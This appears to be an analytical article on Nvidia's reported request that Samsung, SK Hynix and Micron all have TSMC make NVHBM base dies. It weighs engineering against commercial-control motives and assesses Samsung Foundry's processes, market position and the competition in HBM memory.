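Even when designers do this well, the two versions behave differently. Suppose the controller runs at 1 gigahertz, so each clock cycle lasts 1,000 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), and the slowest path in the circuit passes through 25 gates. If each gate and its wiring take 36 picoseconds on one process, the signal arrives after 900 picoseconds, with 100 to spare. If they take 42 on the other, it arrives after 1,050, which is too late. The designers can lower the clock to about 950 megahertz, making the controller roughly 5 percent slower, raise the voltage, which uses more power, or split the path over two cycles, which adds a little delay to each read. Any of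 these fixes leaves Nvidia with controllers that have different characteristics. The engineers must also repeat such checks for many combinations of voltage, temperature and manufacturing variation, since a chip that works when cool may fail when hot.

The PHY is harder to move to another process than the controller, because much of it isn't generated from code. Its drivers, receivers and clock circuits are analogue and depend on exact voltages and timing, and engineers size many of their transistors individually. TSMC's 3nm process uses FinFETs, which designers strengthen by adding whole fins. Samsung's 2nm process uses gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate surrounds stacked sheets of silicon whose width designers can vary. A driver sized in fins therefore has no exact equivalent in Samsung's process, so the team has to redraw the circuit, simulate it again and usually build a test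 chip before relying on it. Small timing differences matter because Nvidia's private link leaves so little time for each bit.

Nvidia sells a processor with one stated memory bandwidth. If one supplier's stacks reached 4.7 terabytes per second and another's only 4.3, Nvidia would have to rate every processor for the slower stacks, sell two grades, or reject the slower stacks and lose part of its supply. None of these options is attractive while memory is so scarce.

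The next step is qualification, in which the customer tests a part before it may go into a product. The memory maker tests the new base die and builds stacks on it, and the customer runs those stacks with its processor at different temperatures and over long periods. This can be very slow. Asia Business Daily wrote in 2024 that Nvidia's qualification of Samsung's HBM had reportedly gone on for more than a year, with no clear end date and rumours of disagreement over yield and heat. Qualifying a second base die need not take that long, but Nvidia would risk another such delay.

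The comparison below assumes that Nvidia supplies the design and that Samsung is the only company to use a second process.

| | All three suppliers on TSMC's process | Samsung on its own process, the others on TSMC's |
|---|---|---|
| Code for the controller | Written once | Written once, with some changes |
| Layout of the controller | One | Two |
| PHY and other analogue circuits | One design | Two designs |
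| Mask sets | At least one | At least two |
| Base-die versions to test with each processor | One | Two |
| Complete stacks to qualify with each processor | Three | Three, or four if Samsung sells both versions |
| If TSMC runs short of capacity | No substitute | Samsung could make some of the dies |

Nvidia plans to use NVHBM itself and also offers it to partners, and each additional processor means more testing. With four processors, Nvidia would have to check four pairings of base die and processor if there were one version of the base die, and eight if there were two. Complete stacks from three suppliers would still make twelve combinations with those processors, even with a common process, because the core dies and assembly differ between suppliers. A common process therefore reduces Nvidia's testing but doesn't come close to eliminating it. It also lets engineers who find a fault check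 the memory or the bonding before suspecting the controller.

The table lists "at least one" mask set because Nvidia has not said how much of the base die the suppliers will share. JEDEC's standard lets each memory maker choose how to arrange the connections between its core dies and its base die. Unless Nvidia standardises those connections too, Samsung's version will need a different arrangement of vias from SK Hynix's, even if TSMC makes both. In that case, Nvidia could reuse the controller and the private link as finished blocks and keep most of the benefit, but each supplier would still have its own layout.

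Nvidia probably asked for 1c DRAM, the newer generation, to set a minimum standard for speed and power rather than to make the stacks uniform. Three customers can share a foundry process, but 1c is only the name of a generation. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron each develop their own version in their own factories, with their own cell designs, so three stacks with 1c core dies could still differ a good deal.

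Uniformity also doesn't explain the choice of TSMC, since all three memory makers could in principle have used Samsung's process. That was never very likely, because SK Hynix and Micron would have had to buy a critical part from a direct competitor and show it their volumes and schedules in advance. Nvidia also had its own reasons to prefer TSMC. TSMC already makes Nvidia's Rubin processors on a 3nm process, so Nvidia has a working HBM4 controller there. And if the Commercial Times was right in August 2025 that Nvidia had begun developing a 3nm base die, that work was more than a year old when the Seoul newspaper published its story, and Nvidia would have had to redo much of it to use Samsung's process.

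A second foundry could justify its expense by protecting the buyer against a shortage or an earthquake at the first and by giving the buyer someone else to bargain with. Whether it saves money depends on volume. Suppose a second version costs $100 million to lay out, equip with masks and qualify, and each die then comes $10 cheaper. Nvidia would need 10 million base dies to break even, enough for 1.25 million processors with eight stacks each. These figures are invented, but the same calculation applies to real ones. Hsiao noted in September that the industry was already questioning whether a second source of base dies is automatically cheaper.

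### Control over the design

Nvidia may also have commercial reasons, which it probably wouldn't state in a request to suppliers. Whoever designs the base die decides what the memory can do and which processors can use it, and can claim part of the price. The memory maker designs it for standard HBM, but Nvidia takes over at least the controller and the link for NVHBM.

*NVIDIA Reportedly Eyes Small-Scale HBM Base Die Production in 2027* (TrendForce, 2025) summarises an August 2025 report in the Commercial Times, published before the name NVHBM was known. The newspaper interpreted Nvidia's own base die as a move into the market for custom AI chips, since Nvidia could offer it to other chip designers through NVLink Fusion and strengthen its control of the ecosystem around its products. A week after the 2026 announcement, 서 (2026) wrote in *엔비디아가 바꾼 HBM 룰…삼성 '수직통합'·SK '개방연합' 격돌* that Nvidia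 was now designing the internal structure of HBM directly, and that this had opened a new phase in the competition between Samsung and SK Hynix. The headline contrasted Samsung's vertical integration with SK Hynix's open alliance. Seven weeks later, if the Seoul newspaper is right, Samsung had given up part of that integration for Nvidia.

Control would give Nvidia leverage over both chip designers and memory makers. Designers who adopt the private link would depend on Nvidia for their memory interface, and memory makers would become easier to replace. If Samsung's and SK Hynix's stacks contain the same controller made on the same process, Nvidia can shift orders between them with less risk of unexpected problems, and neither company can charge extra for a better base die.

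The base die costs enough that buying it directly from TSMC could noticeably reduce both Nvidia's bill and the memory maker's profit. If a stack costs 100 to produce, including 20 for the base die (the top of Business Post's estimate for SK Hynix), and the memory maker charges twice its costs, Nvidia pays 200. If Nvidia instead bought the base die from TSMC for 20 and supplied it to the memory maker, it would pay 160 for the rest, or 180 in total. The memory maker's profit would fall from 100 to 80.

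This only sketches a possible motive. None of the accounts of the Seoul story says who will buy the base dies from TSMC. In a shortage, the memory maker could also raise the price of the remaining parts. According to 권, Samsung said in October that it had sold all its 2027 HBM at its target prices and that customers were asking for more. Nvidia may want interchangeable suppliers because it has so little bargaining power over them now, but interchangeability does not help much when all three have sold out.

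The Commercial Times doubted that an Nvidia base die would win over many chip designers. Cloud companies had invested in their own chips to depend less on Nvidia, and the newspaper thought the effect on the firms that help them might be limited. Annapurna Labs' agreement to work with NVHBM counts somewhat against that prediction, although it isn't tied to any particular chip. The newspaper's sources also gave a simpler explanation for Nvidia's involvement, saying that memory makers lacked the circuit blocks and design skills for a sophisticated base die. This is less convincing for Samsung, which designs processors and had run its own experiments with a similar interface.

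### The report that TSMC might make DRAM

In November 2026, The Information reported that TSMC had begun drawing up plans to make 3D DRAM at Nvidia's request, according to TechNode's *TSMC reaffirms logic foundry focus after report on 3D DRAM plans* (2026). The report, which cited two people with direct knowledge of the matter, suggested that Nvidia's ambitions in memory go beyond the base die. 3D DRAM stacks memory cells vertically within a chip to fit in more of them, whereas HBM stacks finished chips.

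A TSMC spokesperson responded within days that the company always focuses on its core business, "dedicated IC foundry", and described its mission as supplying the logic chip industry. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC denies exploring 3D DRAM at Nvidia's request* treats this as essentially a denial. But the quoted words do not mention DRAM or Nvidia, and a company could say the same while a small team studied the idea. *TSMC reaffirms foundry focus after report of 3D DRAM plans for Nvidia* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that people in Taiwan's chip industry considered a large-scale move into DRAM unlikely in the near term. According to Tom's Hardware, the technology is still years from commercial use.

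If the 3D DRAM report is true, Nvidia wants more than uniform base dies. Having a foundry make DRAM would add a fourth supplier, one without a memory business to protect, rather than align the existing three. That would give Nvidia more influence over the memory makers. But Nvidia may only want more capacity, since Tom's Hardware connects the request to strained DRAM supplies and rising prices, and Samsung expects the shortage to last into 2028. The report also relies on two anonymous sources, and TSMC has come close to denying it, so it adds only a little to the case that Nvidia is after control.

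### What would tell the motives apart

A common process serves both consistent performance and commercial control. Once Nvidia's controller is in the base die, Nvidia has good reason to want one process, because moving a circuit between foundries is difficult. That difficulty does not explain why Nvidia would offer the controller to other companies' chip designers or keep the link's protocol unpublished. A wish for control explains those choices better, but it would not by itself require TSMC, since Nvidia could own a design and have two foundries make it. The engineering reason therefore seems sufficient to explain the request that the Seoul newspaper describes, though the commercial one probably added to its appeal for Nvidia.

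The contracts would be the best evidence of how much of the memory's value Nvidia is taking. If Nvidia buys the base dies from TSMC itself, or charges a fee for each stack that contains its controller, it is taking a share. Its share is smaller if the memory makers buy the dies and set their own prices for the stacks. It would also matter whether Samsung may sell NVHBM stacks to chip designers outside NVLink Fusion.

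Nvidia's answers to two technical proposals would reveal just as much about whether it wants consistent performance or control. First, Samsung could ask to design everything in the base die except the controller and the link, while still using TSMC's process. If Nvidia wants only consistent performance, it would have little reason to refuse as long as the results matched. Second, Samsung could ask to make Nvidia's complete design in its own foundry. Nvidia would have little reason to refuse if it wants only control, because the design would remain its own, but if it is worried about uneven performance, it would agree only under pressure. Samsung is reportedly already studying something like this second proposal as a backup in case TSMC cannot meet demand.

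## What the choice shows about Samsung Foundry

If Samsung is considering its own foundry as a backup, it presumably believes the foundry could make Nvidia's base dies. Nvidia may disagree. It may have made its reported request because it judged Samsung's advanced processes not good enough, or because it wanted all three suppliers to use one process and TSMC's was the only one they could share.

In 張's account, the newspaper's sources gave only the common-process explanation. That does not rule out quality as a reason, because a customer that doubts Samsung's factories has little reason to say so while it is trying to buy as much Samsung memory as it can. Both explanations could also be true. If quality was the obstacle, a cloud company ordering its own custom HBM may have the same doubts. If Nvidia only needed a process that SK Hynix and Micron would accept, Samsung would have lost the order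 even with a flawless process.

The 4nm process has the best record of Samsung's advanced processes, but it is an older generation than the one Nvidia reportedly asked for, so Samsung's 3nm and 2nm processes are a closer comparison.

### The 3nm process since 2022

Samsung announced the start of 3nm production on 30 June 2022, six months before TSMC. It switched to gate-all-around transistors at 3nm, while TSMC kept FinFETs for one more generation. The early start brought in few outside customers. Press reports named a Chinese designer of cryptocurrency-mining chips as the first. The best-known chips that followed were Samsung's own, a smartwatch processor in 2024 and the Exynos 2500 phone processor in 2025. Samsung's main phones for 2025, the Galaxy S25 series, used a Qualcomm processor that TSMC made at 3nm. That year Google also moved its Tensor phone processors, which Samsung had made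 since 2021, to TSMC's 3nm process.

The usual explanation is yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Samsung has never published a yield for 3nm. Korean press estimates in late 2024 ranged from about 20 percent for the newer version of the process to 50 or 60 percent for the older one. Outsiders can't check those estimates, but Samsung's choice of another company's processor for the Galaxy S25 supports them, since its phone business had strong reasons to prefer an in-house chip.

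A simple model shows what such yields would mean for a base die. If fatal defects fall on a wafer at random, the yield is

Y = e^(−A × D)

where A is the chip's area in square centimetres and D is the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre. The areas and defect rates in this table are round numbers for illustration, not measurements of any foundry.

| Chip | Area | Yield with 0.5 defects per cm² | Yield with 0.1 defects per cm² |
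|---|---|---|---|
| Phone processor | 1 cm² | 61% | 90% |
| HBM base die | 1.3 cm² | 52% | 88% |
| Large AI processor | 8 cm² | 2% | 45% |

A process can therefore have too many defects for large AI processors and still be adequate for base dies. At the higher defect rate, Samsung would need about 1.7 times as many wafers to make the same number of good base dies. It would test the dies before stacking memory on them, so bad ones would waste money and capacity but would rarely end up in Nvidia's products. Phone processors and base dies are similar in size, so the yield of one is a fair guide to the yield of the other.

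Samsung's 3nm record is the best evidence for the view that quality drove the choice, since customers with alternatives mostly avoided that process, Samsung's first with gate-all-around transistors. But the record is not evidence that Nvidia considered 3nm for NVHBM, and Samsung's reported backup plan also calls for 2nm instead of 3nm.

### The 2nm process in late 2026

Samsung's first-generation 2nm process was already in mass production by October 2025, TrendForce noted at the time. S&P Global (2026) reported in May that Samsung would begin producing phone chips on the second generation in the second half of 2026. Samsung said on its 29 October results call that it still planned to start before the end of the year.

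*삼성전자 "내년 8나노 이하 가동률 100% 넘을 것"…美 테일러 팹 가동* (권, 2026) reports that Samsung also said on the call that it was working to stabilise the yield of its 2nm process. Samsung gave no figure, but the word "stabilise" suggests that the yield is not yet where Samsung wants it, though every foundry keeps improving its yields.

Samsung Foundry's orders seem to be improving. Kang Seok-chae, a vice president of the foundry business, expected it to win more than twice as many 2nm projects in 2026 as in 2025. New orders came mainly from designers of high-performance computing chips, including a large hyperscaler (a company that runs very big data centres). But the number of projects doesn't measure their size, and a design usually takes a year or more to reach production. Samsung expects a major customer's new 2nm product to enter mass production in the second half of 2027 and considerably raise the utilisation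 of its advanced lines. So the 2nm lines probably have spare capacity until then.

That customer may well be Tesla. In July 2025 Samsung disclosed a contract worth 22.8 trillion won, about $16.5 billion, that runs to the end of 2033. Elon Musk then identified Tesla as the customer and said Samsung's new factory in Taylor, Texas, would make Tesla's AI6 chip. Spread evenly, the contract is worth about $2 billion a year, or roughly 15 percent of Samsung Foundry's revenue at its mid-2026 rate. Financial News' *Samsung Electronics* (2025) reported record orders for the third quarter of 2025, which Samsung attributed to large 2nm orders. The Tesla contract probably accounts for much of that record.

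Tesla signed before the process had a production record, so the contract shows that a demanding customer was willing to take a risk on Samsung, perhaps for the price or the American location. It does not show that the yields were good. Musk also said that Samsung would let Tesla help make production more efficient, so Tesla may have expected some trouble. The Taylor factory also seems to be running late. In its results for the third quarter of 2025, Samsung (2025) listed starting operations there among its tasks for 2026, but a year later it was planning to start in 2027.

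Companies that can't get enough supply from TSMC are the latest sign of demand for Samsung's foundry. *TSMC's 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key* (Lee, 2026), published on 2 December, says Amazon and Google are reportedly considering Samsung as a manufacturer. Google would be returning to a foundry it left only a year earlier. But the headline attributes Samsung's opportunity to TSMC's shortage and makes it conditional on yield, which resembles the backup role that Samsung reportedly has in mind for its foundry in NVHBM.

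In October 2026, a buyer would have had to take more on trust with Samsung's 2nm process than with TSMC's 3nm process, which had been making large AI processors in volume. This gives some support to the view that Samsung chose TSMC for quality, though the doubt is more about timing and supply than about the 2nm process's eventual performance. The evidence does not show that Samsung's process could not make Nvidia's base die, and no public test compares the same base die on both processes.

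### Market share and results

The research firm TrendForce put TSMC's share of the foundry market at 72.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, which Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) describes as a record. *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* (蘇, 2026) gives the revenues of the three largest foundries.

| Foundry | Revenue, Q2 2026 | Change from Q1 | Market share |
|---|---|---|---|
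| TSMC | almost $40.2 billion | +12.1% | 72.5% |
| Samsung Foundry | $3.26 billion | +1.8% | 5.9% |
| SMIC (China) | just over $3 billion | +20% | 5.4% |

TSMC's revenue was about twelve times Samsung's. Samsung's revenue rose modestly, but its share fell because its competitors grew faster. TrendForce attributes Samsung's growth to new orders for HBM base dies, which came from inside the company, and to higher prices for processes at 5nm and below.

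Market share is a poor measure of how good a process is. SMIC has nearly caught up with Samsung (Evertiq, *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record*, 2026), yet export controls keep it from buying the machines that Samsung uses for its most advanced chips. Older processes, for products such as power chips and displays, still bring in a lot of money. Samsung's gap with TSMC does show that most customers for advanced chips have gone to TSMC, but some chose it partly because they had used it before. A chip designer that has used TSMC for years owns circuit blocks that fit TSMC's processes, and its engineers know TSMC's design rules.

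Samsung's price increase is slight evidence to the contrary, because a foundry can't easily charge more for lines that nobody wants. But TSMC's 5nm, 4nm and 3nm lines were full, so Samsung may have been able to raise prices because its competitor was short of capacity.

Samsung does not publish a profit figure for the foundry. *Samsung Foundry could finally return to profit after four years* (Farooqui, 2026) reported in June that the business had lost billions of dollars every year since 2022 because it had too few orders to cover the cost of its factories. It also reported that observers now expected a profit in the third quarter of 2026, one quarter earlier than before. HardverFokusz.hu puts the loss at 6.74 trillion won for 2025 and forecasts a loss of 3.92 trillion for 2026, but it gives no source, so these figures are only a rough guide.

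Samsung's third-quarter results do not show whether its foundry made a profit. The only profit figure, 106.5 trillion won, is for the whole chip division, according to Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026). *Samsung Q3 2026 Revenue Surges 127% to KRW 195.3 Trillion* (Baburajan, 2026) reports that the foundry's revenue and profitability improved, which could mean a small profit or a smaller loss. Samsung expected foundry revenue to grow by at least 10% in the fourth quarter.

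If HardverFokusz.hu's estimate is about right, the foundry's losses for all of 2026 come to less than 4 percent of what the chip division earned in three months. Samsung could easily afford to protect its foundry by refusing Nvidia's request, but it has far more to lose in memory.

The losses are only weak evidence for the quality explanation. Advanced factories cost billions whether or not they are busy, so a foundry with few orders loses money even when its technology is sound. The outlook has also changed. Kang told investors that in 2027 demand would greatly exceed capacity across all processes at 8nm and below, with utilisation above 100 percent. A factory can run above its rated capacity for a while, but the forecast mainly means that Samsung expects more orders than it can fill. This is a company's forecast to its own investors, and it doesn't separate customers who prefer Samsung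 from those TSMC turned away.

### What Nvidia already buys from Samsung Foundry

Nvidia's own purchases are more informative than the market as a whole. Samsung's last large order for Nvidia graphics chips was for the RTX 3000 series, released in 2020. Nvidia then moved its GPUs to TSMC. SamMobile (2026) reported in March that Nvidia had returned to Samsung with the Groq 3, a processor for running language models. Samsung makes the chip on a version of its 4nm process, with 98 billion transistors and 500 megabytes of fast on-chip memory. At the launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, thanked Samsung and said its people were "working as hard as they can".

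The order is only a limited endorsement of Samsung Foundry, because Groq, the start-up that designed the chip, had chosen Samsung's 4nm process in 2023. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology only in December 2025, about three months before the launch, so it took over a design that already suited Samsung's factory. Still, Nvidia would hardly have sold such a large and complicated processor under its own name if it considered the process unreliable.

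HBM4 provides better evidence. Samsung's HBM4 stacks have a 4nm base die from its own foundry, and *Samsung has an advantage over its rivals to supply NVHBM chips* (Shaik, 2026) reports that Samsung began mass production of HBM4 for Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform this year. Nvidia therefore accepted Samsung's process when the memory maker could choose it, which favours the common-process reading. But NVHBM requires more of a base die than HBM4 does, so success at 4nm doesn't prove that Samsung could match a 3nm TSMC die.

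Samsung makes many of these dies at Pyeongtaek, south of Seoul. In March, TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Allocates 50%+ of Pyeongtaek Foundry Capacity to HBM4 Base Die* (2026) relayed a report from the Korean newspaper Hankyung that utilisation there had passed 90 percent. Samsung would devote more than half of the site's foundry capacity of 30,000 wafers a month to base dies for its own HBM4. According to the newspaper, outside demand had not been enough to fill the lines.

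If base dies take half the lines' capacity and the lines are 90 percent full, other customers' orders fill only about 40 percent of capacity. Samsung's memory business is the largest customer, so the utilisation figure is weak evidence of outside confidence in Samsung Foundry. It does show that the factory can make base dies in quantity.

The reported share may also be too high as an average. At about 400 base dies per wafer, 15,000 wafers a month would yield about 70 million dies a year before losses. Hankyung put Samsung's HBM4 output for 2026 at more than 5.5 billion gigabits, or about 19 million stacks of 36 gigabytes. Low early yields and stockpiling for 2027 might explain some of the difference, but "more than half" seems more likely to describe a peak or a planned share.

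陳 (2026) argued for something like the quality reading in *NVIDIA輝達NVHBM系列 2*, six weeks before the Seoul newspaper's story. The Taiwanese commentary gives several technical reasons why NVHBM's base die had to go to TSMC, but they are weaker than they sound. The first is that the controller needs denser circuits than memory makers' own processes allow. This does not rule out Samsung Foundry.

陳 also argues that TSMC can coordinate the design rules of the base die with those of its CoWoS packaging. This could make development easier, but CoWoS packages already include Samsung HBM4 stacks whose base dies TSMC didn't make. Finally, 陳 claims that a TSMC base die would match the processor's thermal expansion better. But both foundries build their chips on silicon, which expands by the same amount whoever processes it. The wiring on top differs a little, but the bigger mismatches are between silicon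 and the other materials in the package.

### The turnkey offer

Samsung is the only company that makes advanced memory, manufactures other companies' logic chips and packages the two together. Under its turnkey offer, a customer could bring a processor design, and Samsung would make the processor, the HBM stacks and their base dies, mount everything on the interposer and deliver the finished package. The customer would deal with one company instead of three or four, and suppliers couldn't blame each other if something failed.

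Samsung promoted this heavily in 2026, with HBM4 as its showpiece. In March it signed a memorandum of understanding with the chip designer AMD, which named Samsung as a primary supplier of HBM4 for the Instinct MI455X processor. They also agreed to explore working together on foundry work. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, attended the ceremony in Pyeongtaek, and Samsung described its combination of HBM4, foundry and packaging as unmatched, according to Digital Today. On 8 June the head of Samsung's chip division, Jun Young-hyun, met Huang to discuss HBM4E, HBM5 and foundry services.

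Analysts at Mirae Asset Securities made a similar argument, predicting that the base die would become more important with HBM4E and HBM5 and that in-house manufacturing would distinguish Samsung from its rivals. Digital Today also credits the one-stop offer for an order from Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company. Samsung has been developing Neuralink's fourth-generation chip at 4nm since late 2025. The outlet was less sure about the memory itself. Thinner dies and denser connections were bending the wafers for both base and core dies, and analysts at Hanwha Investment & Securities had found much lower yields for HBM4 than for HBM3E at all three suppliers. Because SK Hynix and Micron had lower yields too, the problem is weak evidence about Samsung's foundry in particular.

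Shaik made the most direct version of the turnkey argument for NVHBM on 28 August, two days after Nvidia's announcement, suggesting that Samsung could beat SK Hynix and Micron to the orders. Because Samsung has its own logic foundry, its engineers could adjust the base die and the core dies together, without waiting for space in TSMC's factories.

That argument was reasonable, and it would have mattered if Nvidia had let each supplier build NVHBM in its own way. But it depended on the base die being Samsung's product. NVHBM made the base die largely Nvidia's product, so Nvidia could specify the process. All three memory makers could buy from TSMC, so SK Hynix and Micron no longer needed a logic foundry of their own, and Samsung's ability to make a base die became useful mainly as a backup.

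Losing the NVHBM base die leaves Samsung supplying only memory for that product, but doesn't reduce what it can offer AMD or a cloud company that wants one supplier for everything. Nvidia never bought the full package for its GPUs, since TSMC makes the processors and assembles them with the memory. The base die was the only logic chip Samsung supplied for them. 陳's conclusion in September that NVHBM meant the complete failure of Samsung's one-stop strategy therefore goes too far. Reuters, citing the same Seoul newspaper, reported that Samsung plans to keep its in-house model for standard HBM and for other customers' custom products.

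The money at stake is harder to estimate. The research firm TechInsights puts the base die at about 15 percent of the cost of an HBM4 stack, according to Digital Today, and an NVHBM base die on a newer process would probably cost more. But an in-house order mostly moves money between Samsung businesses. Suppose TSMC charges $50 for a base die that Samsung Foundry could make for an extra $35 in materials and running costs. Samsung as a whole loses $15 on each die it buys if the foundry's lines would otherwise stand idle, but nothing if another customer would pay $50 for the same capacity. Kang's forecast for 2027 would put Samsung close to the second case, at least at 4nm.

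A foundry also improves its yields by running wafers, finding out what went wrong and adjusting the machines. Base dies would suit this on a new process, because they are small enough that many would work even at a fairly high defect rate, and Nvidia would order them by the million. TSMC needs this experience less, but Samsung could have used NVHBM's volume to prepare its 2nm process for larger and more valuable chips.

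Samsung also loses the chance to cite the largest buyer of HBM as a customer for a custom base die. Its salespeople will now have to explain to other buyers why Samsung's own memory business went to TSMC. They can say that Nvidia wanted the same process for everyone, which is a reasonable answer and probably the correct one.

### How much the request reveals

Nvidia would probably have made much the same request even if Samsung's processes had been as good as TSMC's, because SK Hynix and Micron would still have avoided a competitor's foundry. The news is therefore weak evidence about Samsung's quality.

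Some invented probabilities make this clearer. Suppose Nvidia would make this request with a probability of 98 percent if Samsung's processes were inadequate and 90 percent if they were good. Someone who had considered the two possibilities equally likely should, after reading the news, put the chance that they are inadequate at

0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 0.90) ≈ 52 percent

which is hardly a change. One could object that a really good Samsung process would have tempted Nvidia to make an exception and gain a second source, particularly with TSMC's 3nm lines full. If that lowers the 90 percent to 70, the answer rises to 58 percent. Nvidia's reported refusal to make an exception from the start is thus where Samsung's quality may have played a part.

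The 2nm backup plan that 黃 describes is slight evidence that Nvidia has not rejected the process outright, because Samsung would be wasting its time if Nvidia had told it the process was unacceptable. But the sources describe only what Samsung is studying, and none reports that Nvidia has agreed to test a 2nm die.

The timing may reconcile the two readings. If Nvidia had settled on a 3nm base die by August 2025, it did so at a bad time for Samsung. Google had just taken its phone processors to TSMC, Samsung's 3nm process had hardly any outside customers, and its 2nm process was only about to enter mass production. Nvidia would have had good reason to doubt Samsung, even if its other reasons for choosing TSMC were enough. By October 2026 Samsung had a proven 4nm base die and a growing list of 2nm orders, but Nvidia's design was more than a year old.

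## What Samsung gains and loses in the contest for Nvidia's orders

When the reported request reached Samsung, its memory business was recovering much faster than its foundry. *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* (박, 2026) cites Counterpoint Research estimates that Samsung's share of HBM revenue more than doubled in a year. Most of the gain came in the second quarter of 2026, when its HBM4 shipments rose sharply. The Swiss bank UBS expects Samsung to lead the HBM market narrowly in 2027, measured by bits shipped.

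| | SK Hynix | Samsung | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM revenue, Q2 2025 | 64% | 15% | about 21% |
| HBM revenue, Q1 2026 | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| HBM revenue, Q2 2026 | 50% | 33% | 18% |
| HBM bits shipped, 2027 (UBS forecast) | 39% | 41% | about 20% |

The figures marked "about" are what the other two suppliers leave over.

Samsung may already have overtaken SK Hynix in HBM revenue. The brokerage Bernstein estimated third-quarter 2026 HBM revenue at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix, using South Korean export statistics for the regions where each company makes or packages its HBM (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*).

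Bernstein's estimate is hard to reconcile with Counterpoint's. Its quarterly growth rates of 33 percent for Samsung and 11 percent for SK Hynix imply second-quarter figures of about $6.5 billion for Samsung and $6.8 billion for SK Hynix. Counterpoint put SK Hynix about 50 percent ahead of Samsung in that quarter. Applying Bernstein's growth rates to Counterpoint's shares would still leave SK Hynix about 25 percent ahead in the third quarter.

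Samsung's October statement to investors also points to a smaller gain. The company said it seemed to have met its goal of an HBM share equal to its share of all DRAM, which TrendForce put at 37.8 percent for the third quarter (박, *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*, 2026). If Samsung had 37.8 percent of HBM and Micron kept its 18 percent, SK Hynix would have about 44 percent and still be first. Counterpoint, too, expects Samsung to become the largest HBM supplier only in 2027 (凤凰网, *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%*, 2026).

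Nvidia has not published how it divides its HBM4 orders for Vera Rubin. The usual figure, about two-thirds for SK Hynix, is a forecast from January 2026, before SK Hynix's HBM4 ran late. Borecraft's *The HBM4E sampling race obscures who actually holds Rubin* (2026), a blog post drafted with AI assistance, credits the forecast to TrendForce.

The October results suggest that the split was more even by the third quarter. HBM4 made up about 60 percent of Samsung's HBM revenue, or $5.2 billion on Bernstein's estimate. SK Hynix expected HBM4 to overtake HBM3E only in the fourth quarter, so HBM4 could have made up at most half of its $7.6 billion in HBM revenue. On Counterpoint's figures, which are less favorable to Samsung, the two companies' HBM4 sales would still have been roughly level. However, these totals include sales to other customers, such as AMD, and SK Hynix was catching up quickly,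 with exports from the regions where it operates almost doubling between August and September.

Samsung shipped its first 12-layer HBM4E samples on 29 May 2026. Borecraft gives their speed as 16 gigabits per second per wire and 3.6 terabytes per second per stack, but the first figure implies 4.1 terabytes per second per stack. It lists SK Hynix's samples at 4.0 terabytes per second. SK Hynix says it delivered those samples in the second quarter, so it was at most about a month behind Samsung.

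Samsung may also be ahead in qualification. HardverFokusz.hu's *Rekordbevételt ért el a Samsung 2026 harmadik negyedévében* (2026) links to a 7 October headline reporting that Samsung's HBM4E had passed Nvidia's tests. But three weeks later, according to 권's *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 물량 완판...고객사 추가 공급 요청 지속"* (2026), Samsung told investors only that customers had given its samples positive feedback, although it would have had good reason to mention passing the tests.

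### The HBM3E delay and the recovery

Samsung's low point in 2025 resulted from its delay in getting HBM3E through Nvidia's tests. In May 2024, the press reported that the memory had failed because of heat and power consumption, though Samsung disputed this. Korean newspapers reported that the 12-layer version passed in September 2025, about 18 months after Samsung had finished developing it. By then, SK Hynix had been mass-producing its own 12-layer HBM3E for a year.

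Samsung took more technical risk with HBM4. 박 credits Samsung's recovery to its 1c core dies, a generation ahead of the 1b dies its competitors used, and to the 4nm base die from its own foundry. A new DRAM process usually starts with poor yields, so Samsung could easily have repeated its HBM3E delay, but it began commercial shipments in February 2026.

This time SK Hynix had trouble with qualification. TrendForce said in June that problems aligning HBM4's data signals had delayed it and pushed full mass production into the third quarter, according to 권. SK Hynix moved some capacity to ordinary DRAM in the meantime. By October it was shipping 12-layer HBM4 on the schedule agreed with its main customer and had raised its yield target because yields were above plan, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*.

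In 권's account, TrendForce did not say which die caused the signal problem. The base die is a plausible cause, since it contains the circuits that time the data signals, and SK Hynix's was made on a 12nm process. If the base die was the cause, Samsung's choice of 4nm may have helped it reach Nvidia first.

### What a common base die leaves to compete over

With NVHBM, SK Hynix would get the same controller and processor link as Samsung, made on the same process. SK Hynix's HBM4 signal problem would then be less likely to recur, or would at least affect all three suppliers. Samsung would lose whatever advantage its better logic process had given it.

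That advantage was already shrinking. TrendForce's *Samsung's Custom HBM4E Design Reportedly Aimed for Mid-2026* (2026) relays Korean reports from January that SK Hynix would keep TSMC's 12nm process for mainstream base dies and use 3nm for premium ones meant for Nvidia's top GPUs and Google's AI chips. Samsung was reportedly aiming for 2nm in custom HBM. By turning to TSMC for Nvidia's next custom memory, Samsung gave up a possible lead of 2nm over 3nm, though its 2nm process had a short track record. It kept its lead of 4nm over 12nm in HBM4.

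Samsung also loses some engineering work. According to the same reports, it had added 250 engineers for custom projects aimed at Google, Meta and Nvidia, and planned to finish its custom HBM4E design by May or June 2026. An HBM design takes about ten months, and physical layout takes 60 to 70 percent of that time. If Samsung had already laid out a base die for Nvidia on its own process, those six or seven months of work would be of little use at TSMC. The reports don't break down the effort by customer, and much of it may have gone into Google's and Meta's designs.

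The suppliers can still compete on the core dies. A company whose core dies run faster at a given voltage will meet Nvidia's target with more to spare, so it can sell a larger share of its chips and run them cooler.

Stacking matters just as much. If each bond succeeds 99 percent of the time, a 12-layer stack has a 0.99¹², or about 89 percent, chance of surviving. At 99.5 percent, the chance rises to 94 percent. A supplier with the better bonding process gets about 6 percent more stacks from the same dies. Each failed stack also wastes an expensive TSMC base die, so the common process makes good bonding more valuable.

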